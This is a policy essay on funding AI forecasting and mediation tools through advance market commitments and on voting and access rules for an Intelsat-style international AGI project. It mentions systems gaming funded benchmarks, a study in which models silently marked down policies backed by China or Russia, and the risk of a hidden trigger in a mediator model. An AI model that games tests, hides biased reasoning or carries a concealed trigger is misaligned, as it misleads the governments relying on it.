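A government could use an advance market commitment to buy causal forecasts, because it can describe and test the product. If each report compared up to five options for one policy and relied on about 100 forecasts, the forecasts would cost about $800 at FutureSearch's price of $8 each. With some customer support, $1,000 is a reasonable guess at the running cost of a report. The other figures below are suggestions.

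| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Price | $10,000 a report, of which the ministry pays $1,000 and the fund $9,000 |
| Quantity | Up to 5,000 reports, so the fund holds $45 million |
| Test | Predict the results of 200 randomised policy trials before anyone sees them, with an average squared error at least 10% below that of an expert panel and of the best general model |
| Expiry | The system must pass by the end of 2028, and the fund stops paying at the end of 2030 |
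| Afterwards | The supplier keeps selling reports at $1,000 until the end of 2033 |

Several governments would have to pool their trials to reach 200, and luck could still decide a close result. Besides saving money, a copayment like the ministry's $1,000 stops a fund from paying for products that meet the specification but that nobody wants, which is why Kremer and colleagues recommend copayments for new kinds of product.

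A developer deciding whether to take part would estimate

expected profit = *p* × *n* × *m* / (1 + *r*)^*t* − *C*

where *p* is the chance of passing the test, *n* the number of reports sold, *m* the profit on each, *t* the years until the money arrives, *r* the annual return that investors demand, and *C* the cost of development. Suppose the system costs $5 million to build, has a 30% chance of passing and would sell 2,500 reports. The profit on each is $9,000, so the expected income is $6.75 million, apparently more than enough. But if the money arrives after three years and investors want 20% a year, it is worth only $3.9 million today. The developer would lose $1.1 million on average and should refuse.

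| Terms | Developer's expected profit | Expected public spending if the developer takes part |
|---|---|---|
| As drafted | −$1.1 million | $6.8 million |
| With a $2 million grant at the start | $0.9 million | $8.8 million |
| With guaranteed payment for 4,000 reports | $1.3 million | $10.8 million |

The grant is the better remedy because it makes the project worthwhile for less public money. A start-up values a dollar now far more than a dollar in three years. The government would lose the $2 million in seven cases out of ten, but a guarantee would require it to pay for reports that no ministry had ordered.

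If a second company also passed and took half the sales, the first company's expected profit under the original terms would fall to −$3.0 million. Kremer and colleagues warn that, for distant targets, holding back money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first. Because this tool is so uncertain, the sponsors should let the first supplier to pass sell the first 2,500 reports without competition, and rely on the price cap to protect ministries afterwards.

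A mediation tool isn't ready to be funded this way. Chatbots still failed IFIT's latest test of advice on conflicts, so nobody can confidently write a specification for the tool, and there are too few treaties to spread the development cost over thousands of sales. Grants for realistic negotiation tests should come first, followed by a small in-house service for low-stakes talks.

### When the benchmark becomes the product

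MacAskill suggests that governments might measure the promised capability with technical benchmarks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's Forethought paper explains that this can work because a good measure lets a system learn quickly and gives developers a target. But once money depends on the measure, developers will also look for ways to score well without making a better tool. For example, a fund that had rewarded high scores on ForecastBench's market questions would have rewarded systems for repeating the market prices they were shown.

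Live questions prevent memorising, but a developer can still specialise in the usual kinds of question. Under the draft commitment, an independent body should choose the 200 trials after the developer submits its final system, and it shouldn't announce the mix of subjects in advance.

Companies can manipulate the specification before any system exists. Those with a nearly finished product have the most to gain from lobbying over the test, and will argue for one that suits them and excludes their rivals. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products, then making the designs compete for the money.

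#### Paying for what would have happened anyway

In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By summer 2026, a team of bots was statistically tied with a team of professionals. If a government had offered a $20 million prize in February for the first bots to match the professionals, it would have paid for progress that happened without the prize.

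The cost of this mistake is easy to underestimate. If a reward of *R* raises the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, each additional success costs

*R* × *p*₁ / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

If the $20 million reward raises the chance that a tool arrives in time from 40% to 60%, each additional tool costs $60 million, because the government usually pays for a tool that would have arrived in time anyway. If the reward raises the chance from 5% to 25%, each additional tool costs $25 million. Governments should therefore reserve pull funding for tools that the market is unlikely to produce.

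Requiring the system to beat the best general model on the day of the test also helps, because the fund then pays nothing if general models have caught up. This shifts more risk to the developer, since specialised forecasting systems have recently been only about six months ahead. The fund could balance that by paying more for early success, for example $12,000 a report if the system passes by the end of 2027.

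#### The tool nobody uses

A former top-ranked player on the forecasting site Manifold argues in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. According to the essay, funders became attached to forecasting first and then looked for problems it could solve. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replies that the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but can't publish most of the details.

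Both may be right. Confidential work can be valuable, but a public fund can't renew a contract based on successes it isn't allowed to see. The fund could send an auditor with the necessary security clearance to check them.

A $1,000 copayment helps only a little, because the sum is trivial for a ministry and officials might order reports to please whoever set up the fund. The fund could hold back half of its $9,000 until an official records which decision the report was for and what changed as a result. Independent reviewers could check a sample of these records. Officials should get the same credit for recording that nothing changed, or they may report changes that didn't happen. The supplier's payment shouldn't depend on whether anything changed, because that would give the supplier a reason to exaggerate.

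### Matching the money to the bottleneck

Which instrument to use depends on what is holding the tool back. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt identify four inputs.

| Input | Best instrument | First purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Data and evaluation | Grants, and prizes for better tests | A shared register of policy trials with unpublished results |
| Scaffolds and fine-tuning | Prizes, then an advance market commitment | Systems that predict those results |
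| Compute | Subsidies in kind | Time on a public computing cluster |
| Barriers to adoption | In-house work, and payment per use | Secure computers and trained staff in ministries |

The case for public money is clearest for data collection, because a company that pays to collect data can't easily stop competitors from benefiting. The Forethought paper suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting the data directly. It also proposes gathering records of people's past mistakes, which could help train systems that warn decision-makers about similar mistakes.

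Scaffolds become outdated quickly, so a government shouldn't commit to one for years. But a boost that lasts six months is worth buying if governments have to decide during those months how to handle a new danger.

Compute will matter more as AI does more of the research, because a tool's developers will make progress roughly in proportion to the chips they can use. An international project could set aside a fixed share of its chips for helpful tools. It should give developers access to these chips rather than cash, and inspect what they run, because the same chips could speed up the AI research the project is trying to restrict.

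The last input often has little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive reports that decision-makers particularly want to upload confidential documents, which many ministries can't do on a commercial service. The money should go to the ministry's own technical staff, because paying a developer for a more accurate model won't solve that problem.

Governments should pay for the register first, because the advance market commitment can't begin without a test, and the test needs trials that are now scattered among many agencies. They should then offer a prize of perhaps $1 million for the best predictions on the register's first 50 trials. If existing systems do well, the larger fund is unnecessary. If they do badly but some entrants clearly beat the general models, the sponsors will know much better what specification to write and what price to offer.

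## Who decides and who gets access

A project that restricts some AI capabilities and pays for others needs a list of each. Both lists will soon be out of date, so whoever can change them will control much of the policy.

### Votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's draft treaty allocates votes according to equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founding members (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) together hold 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, those that haven't attacked a member or tried to train models above the compute threshold without permission. The remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and companies.

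An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States can pass one alone, and other countries can't pass one without it. A major decision needs two-thirds. The United States can block one alone but needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass it. If all eight other founders agree, the total is 67%, just enough to pass it even if the rest of the world votes against it. The other eight founders would need more than 18 points from non-founding countries to block a major decision without the United States.

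These figures assume that all the equity carries votes, but companies don't get votes, and the draft leaves unclear whether the reserved 10% carries any.

| Equity that votes | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | None |

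The project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares don't count toward the vote total, the United States would start with a two-thirds majority on its own. It would keep that majority after the sale only if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points, or at least 12 if the reserved 10% doesn't vote.

Forethought's summary of the plan includes a rule to prevent this, which also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision. The United States would then need support from five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The treaty text leaves out this rule, along with two protections in case the United States ignores a vote: data-centre kill switches that every founder's leaders can use, and encrypted model weights that take six of the nine founders to unlock.

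The drafters should restore all three, although the United States might refuse. Forethought suggests a milder version of the kill switch, where each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The rule for unlocking the weights also needs correcting, because it would let six founders unlock them without the United States, which is unlikely to accept that.

#### Changing the lists

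The treaty's major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty and enforcing its rules. Changes to the capability lists aren't mentioned. If the lists are part of the treaty, changing them is an amendment and needs a two-thirds vote. If the organisation keeps them separately, changing them is an ordinary decision, which the United States can make alone.

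The United States could take chip design off the restricted list to help an American company, or restrict a capability in which a foreign company was ahead. Approving a large training run also appears to be an ordinary decision, while enforcement is a major one. The United States could therefore approve an American company's training run by itself and later block any penalty for breaking the conditions of that approval.

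A better rule would make it easy to restrict a capability briefly and hard to do anything permanent. A simple majority could impose a non-renewable 90-day restriction. Imposing or lifting a permanent restriction would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders. A mistaken temporary restriction would delay progress by a few months, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. For the helpful list, a third of the votes should be enough to suspend funding until independent assessors have reviewed the item.

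### What Intelsat's votes did in practice

Votes in the original Intelsat depended on each country's expected use of its satellites, which initially gave the United States 60.1%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). New members could reduce the US share, but never below 50.5%.

The 1964 Intelsat treaty (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) listed fourteen matters on which the United States, the largest member, needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without a decision. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't prevent it if those three sided with the United States. The first matter on the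 list was the type of satellite system to build. America's allies in Intelsat therefore had a guaranteed say over the technology, which the AGI treaty doesn't clearly give them.

Members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The allies may have had real influence in private, or they may have seen no point in voting against a majority they couldn't beat.

Intelsat is also a precedent for steering a technology. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have connected rich countries. The US government wanted developing countries to be able to use satellites too, so it favored geostationary ones, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat built that kind. But Comsat, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the first satellite before the allies signed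 the treaty. The first lists of AI capabilities could likewise reflect American choices made before anyone votes, so allies should negotiate the lists before they join.

#### Renegotiation

The allies accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the renegotiated terms greatly reduced that dominance. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, limited any one board member to 40% of the votes. The board could decide an important question with the support of at least four members holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three members, regardless of how many votes those in favour held. The United States could still block a decision under the first rule by itself, but it needed three other members to block one under the second.

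A rule that lets a nearly unanimous board act over the largest member's objection would be good for restricting AI capabilities. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so America's allies gained by waiting to renegotiate. The AGI treaty also delays renegotiation, until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but by then an intelligence explosion could have made the leading country far stronger. The treaty should instead set a fixed date for renegotiation, perhaps three years after signing.

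#### When nobody has two-thirds

Under the draft Intelsat agreement being negotiated in 1971, countries that wanted their own regional satellite system would have to ask Intelsat's assembly whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm. A finding either way needed a two-thirds vote, and the draft had no rule for what would happen if neither got one. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* proposed that the United States treat that outcome as a refusal and promise launches only for systems that two-thirds of the assembly had approved. Johnson saw only the remotest chance that a system would win two-thirds over American opposition.

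The AGI treaty has the same gap. It takes a two-thirds majority to decide whether a country is in good standing, and the United States can block one. That lets it exclude any country if countries have to apply for good standing. If they have good standing from the start, the United States needs allies to remove it. The treaty should start every country in good standing and withdraw that status only on published evidence.

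#### Rivals that restrictions create

The United States also controlled most of the rockets. France and Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie, originally to compete with Intelsat. According to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA launched them in 1974 and 1975 on condition that nobody used them commercially. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, as saying that Symphonie helped lead to Ariane, Europe's own rocket. The condition protected Intelsat for a while, but it gave Europe another reason to stop depending on the United States. Regional satellite systems were competing with Intelsat by the 1980s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

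### A UN body or a single government

A UN-led project would represent far more people but might struggle to change the lists. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, compares several possible models:

- The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen members to agree and no veto from the five permanent ones. China, Russia or the United States could each keep a newly dangerous capability off the restricted list.
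- The International Seabed Authority, which governments set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, has no weighted voting, and the United States never joined.
- ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. It has weighted votes but requires unanimity on its budget, new members and much else.

ITER, the international fusion project, shows that rival countries can build something together. Its requirement for unanimity is tolerable for a reactor that takes decades to build, but could be too slow for updating a list of AI capabilities, which may have to change within a week.

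A project run by the US government alone could act fastest and would share its secrets with fewer people. Other governments would have no votes, so they could check it only by making threats. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* mentions threats to go to war or to withhold essential parts for making chips. Such threats are less likely to work against a consortium, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain.

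A consortium therefore replaces outside pressure with votes inside the project. If those votes have no effect, as in the last two rows of the table, the allies will have given up their leverage for little control. Dutch and Japanese negotiators should make the founders' rule a condition of joining, since their countries can withhold equipment that the United States needs.

### Whether sharing makes rivals less likely to race

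In Forethought's note, MacAskill claims that outsiders with access to helpful AI have less reason to build their own industry and, as they become richer and better informed, more to lose by upsetting the arrangement. He also claims that it can be good if an adversary has certain tools. For example, if both the United States and a rival have AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties, both gain.

The first claim depends on whether a rival that races anyway keeps its access to the shared tools. Suppose holding back is worth 40 to the rival, racing is worth 50, and the tools add 20.

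| Situation | Rival holds back | Rival races | Better choice for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project shares nothing | 40 | 50 | Race |
| Project shares only with countries that hold back | 60 | 50 | Hold back |
| Project shares with everyone | 60 | 70 | Race |
| Project shares only with countries that hold back, but racing could bring a decisive lead | 60 | 90 | Race |

Sharing the tools with everyone doesn't help here, because the rival gets them whether it races or not. Access changes its choice only if it would lose that access by racing. Even then, in the last row, where the rival thinks it could win a decisive lead, the tools would have to be worth more than 50 to stop it, and it is hard to imagine forecasts and tutoring being worth that much. Sharing is therefore most useful early, before anyone believes victory is close, and with countries that are undecided about racing.

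A rival may also be able to copy the tools and then race. Let *b* be the value of the tools, *c* the share of that value it could keep by copying them, and *g* the advantage of racing over holding back without them. Sharing on condition that the rival holds back works only if

*b*(1 − *c*) > *g*

With the numbers in the table, offering access in return for restraint fails once the rival can get half the tools' value by copying them. Distrust has the same effect. If the rival expects a 50% chance of losing access even if it behaves well, the tools are worth only 10 to it, and it has no reason to hold back.

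MacAskill's second claim leads to a different policy. If a neutral mediator raises the chance of a treaty from 20% to 40%, and the treaty would be worth 30 to each side, each side gains 6 on average. A project that withheld the mediator from a rival because it is racing would lose its own gain of 6 too, along with the tool most likely to help end the race. A project should offer a mediator to every state, including those that break the rules, and reward good behaviour with other benefits.

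This argument doesn't cover every helpful tool. A rival could use a forecaster to judge when an attack would succeed, or an AI delegate to take more of the gains from each deal. For each tool, the project should ask whether it would be better off if its rival had that tool.

### Three levels of access

**Open release** means publishing the model's weights. This gives everyone access, lets outsiders inspect the model and doesn't depend on American goodwill. But users can modify the model, and access can't be withdrawn, so it can't be used as an incentive for restraint.

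**Access for countries in good standing** fits the successful row of the payoff table. Under the draft treaty, these countries can buy access to the models the project chooses to offer. They also receive a share of the profits, and members promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project can cut off a country that starts racing, though the country may have copied a lot by then.

**Members-only access** gives outsiders the fewest chances to copy a system, but also the strongest reason to build their own. Europe's response to the limits on Symphonie suggests that capable outsiders will eventually build one.

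The right level varies by tool:

| Tool | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator | Every state | It is useless unless both sides can use it |
| Forecasts of shared dangers | Published | Rivals need the same warning |
| Forecasting service for a government's own questions | Countries in good standing | It is valuable, and the project can withdraw it |
| Tutoring or deliberation model that has passed tests for restricted abilities | Open release | It adds little danger, and outsiders can check it for bias |
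| AI delegate on the project's best model | Members, or both sides in a negotiation if they agree | It could take value from whoever lacks it |
| System that automates AI research | Project staff only | It is the restricted capability |

A right to buy access is of little use if the project has no spare chips. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that AI differs from ordinary software because every additional user takes up computing power that somebody else wants. This constraint matters more for general models than for a narrow service such as forecasting. If 150 countries each asked for 10,000 forecasts a year, the total cost would be $12 million at FutureSearch's price of $8 each. An international project could easily set that much capacity aside.

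#### Copying through the service

Selling access also makes distillation possible. The US government's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Leicht mentions several reports that distillation partly explains the success of developers such as DeepSeek, whose models trail the leading ones by six to nine months.

If those reports are right, *c* in the formula may be large for general models, which would make access to them a weak reward for holding back. Leicht adds that developers would find it very hard to recover their research costs if others copied each model within six months, and expects developers to check customers more strictly and limit what they offer.

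Distillation is less of a problem for the helpful tools than for capable general models, whose long answers can be used to train another model to reason and write code. If a rival copies a mediator, it gets a tool the project wanted it to have. If it copies a forecaster, the project loses some leverage, but the rival probably doesn't get much closer to automated AI research. A forecasting service that gives only short answers also provides much less material for training a model to reason and code, so it can have many more customers.

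#### Project Glasswing as a precedent

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could first find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

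Glasswing is evidence that a developer can give defenders a head start, but also that the head start may be short. It lasted about two months, so a ministry that needs four months to adopt a tool would have gained nothing from it.

The choice of partners is a worse precedent. Leicht describes the published list as a small selection of American companies, which disappointed allied governments and smaller cybersecurity firms. OpenAI also limited access to its comparable model through its Daybreak initiative. Leicht expects the US government to play a larger part in these decisions and eventually use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. A country that fears losing its forecasting service over a tariff dispute will discount the service heavily, as in the example with the 50% chance.

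An international project should choose early users according to what they have at stake. A hospital network in Kenya that runs vulnerable software may need the tool as much as an American bank does. The treaty should also list the only grounds for withdrawing access, and trade disputes should not be among them. Leicht suggests another kind of guarantee. Allies would offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for access, and could cut off the energy if the companies broke the agreement. That could work for Norway or Canada, but most countries have too little to offer.

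### Whether a rival would trust the tools

A Chinese official has good reason to distrust an AI forecaster or mediator built by a project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes. The operator could read the official's questions, and the model might favour one side even if nobody intended it to.

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, July 2026) tested four models for this kind of bias. The models scored two policies from 0 to 100, a shared digital platform for customs and a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. The text stayed the same except for a statement that the United States, the EU, China or Russia supported the policy. In one version of the experiment the models gave only a number, and in the other they added a short justification.

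| Model | US support, number only | China support, number only | US support, with reasons | China support, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

Scores with EU support were close to those with American support. Russian support generally led to lower scores than Chinese support, and Gemini's score without reasons was 36.2 with Russian support. Claude Sonnet's bias against China was much stronger on security. Chinese support lowered its score by 8 points for the customs platform and by about 27 for the cyber platform, which is closer to the subject of an AI treaty.

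DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, showed almost no bias until it had to explain its scores, and then it marked China down by about 13 points. China therefore couldn't avoid this bias just by insisting on a Chinese model. People usually ask a model for reasons to make it more transparent, but here asking also changed the scores.

The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, and most of the models tested are no longer the best available. Chupilkin also notes that it can be reasonable to consider who supports a policy, since trust affects whether countries will carry it out. A forecaster asked whether a treaty will last should take the parties' records into account. The problem is that the models considered the supporter without being asked to and, when they gave only a number, without disclosing it. A mediator that did the same could propose worse terms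 to China for an identical offer.

#### Making a tool checkable by both sides

Both sides should take part in the name-swapping test already suggested for mediators, and apply it to forecasters too. Each should write half of the cases in its own language and keep them secret until the test. Chupilkin recommends testing with and without explanations, because leaving them out may hide some biases and including them may exaggerate others. The tests also need to be much larger. If a model's scores typically vary by 10 points between runs, reliably finding a 2-point bias takes about 400 runs for each country name, compared with 20 in this study. Removing the names is a useful precaution, but a model can often identify a country from its army, its neighbours or its chip industry.

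A forecaster also needs a track record that both sides believe. Each government could keep an encrypted copy of the forecaster's predictions and open it once the outcomes are known. The record should show separate results for questions about each side, because a forecaster could be accurate on average and still consistently overestimate the chance that China will break a promise.

Governments don't need to trust a mediator's judgement as much, since each can compare the proposed terms with its own priorities and refuse them. Two mediators, one built on an American model and one on a Chinese model, could also work on the same case and propose only terms that both recommend. That would double the number of systems holding each side's secrets, making confidentiality more important. Both governments would want to inspect the code and weights, guard the computers together at a neutral site, and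 confirm that the system there is the one they tested. The project couldn't allow this for its most capable model, because inspection would reveal the weights, so it would have to use a weaker model that it was willing to show to a rival.

Even with full access to a model's weights, governments might not find a hidden instruction that activates only in certain negotiations. They should therefore start by using the model in disputes where a biased proposal would do little harm, such as those over inspection schedules, and keep their most sensitive negotiating limits out of the system.

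Under the draft treaty, changing how a shared mediator works after its release could be an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone, and no rival would accept that. A separate board should run the mediator and the published forecasts. The governments that use them should have equal votes, and neither system should change unless both sides approve.
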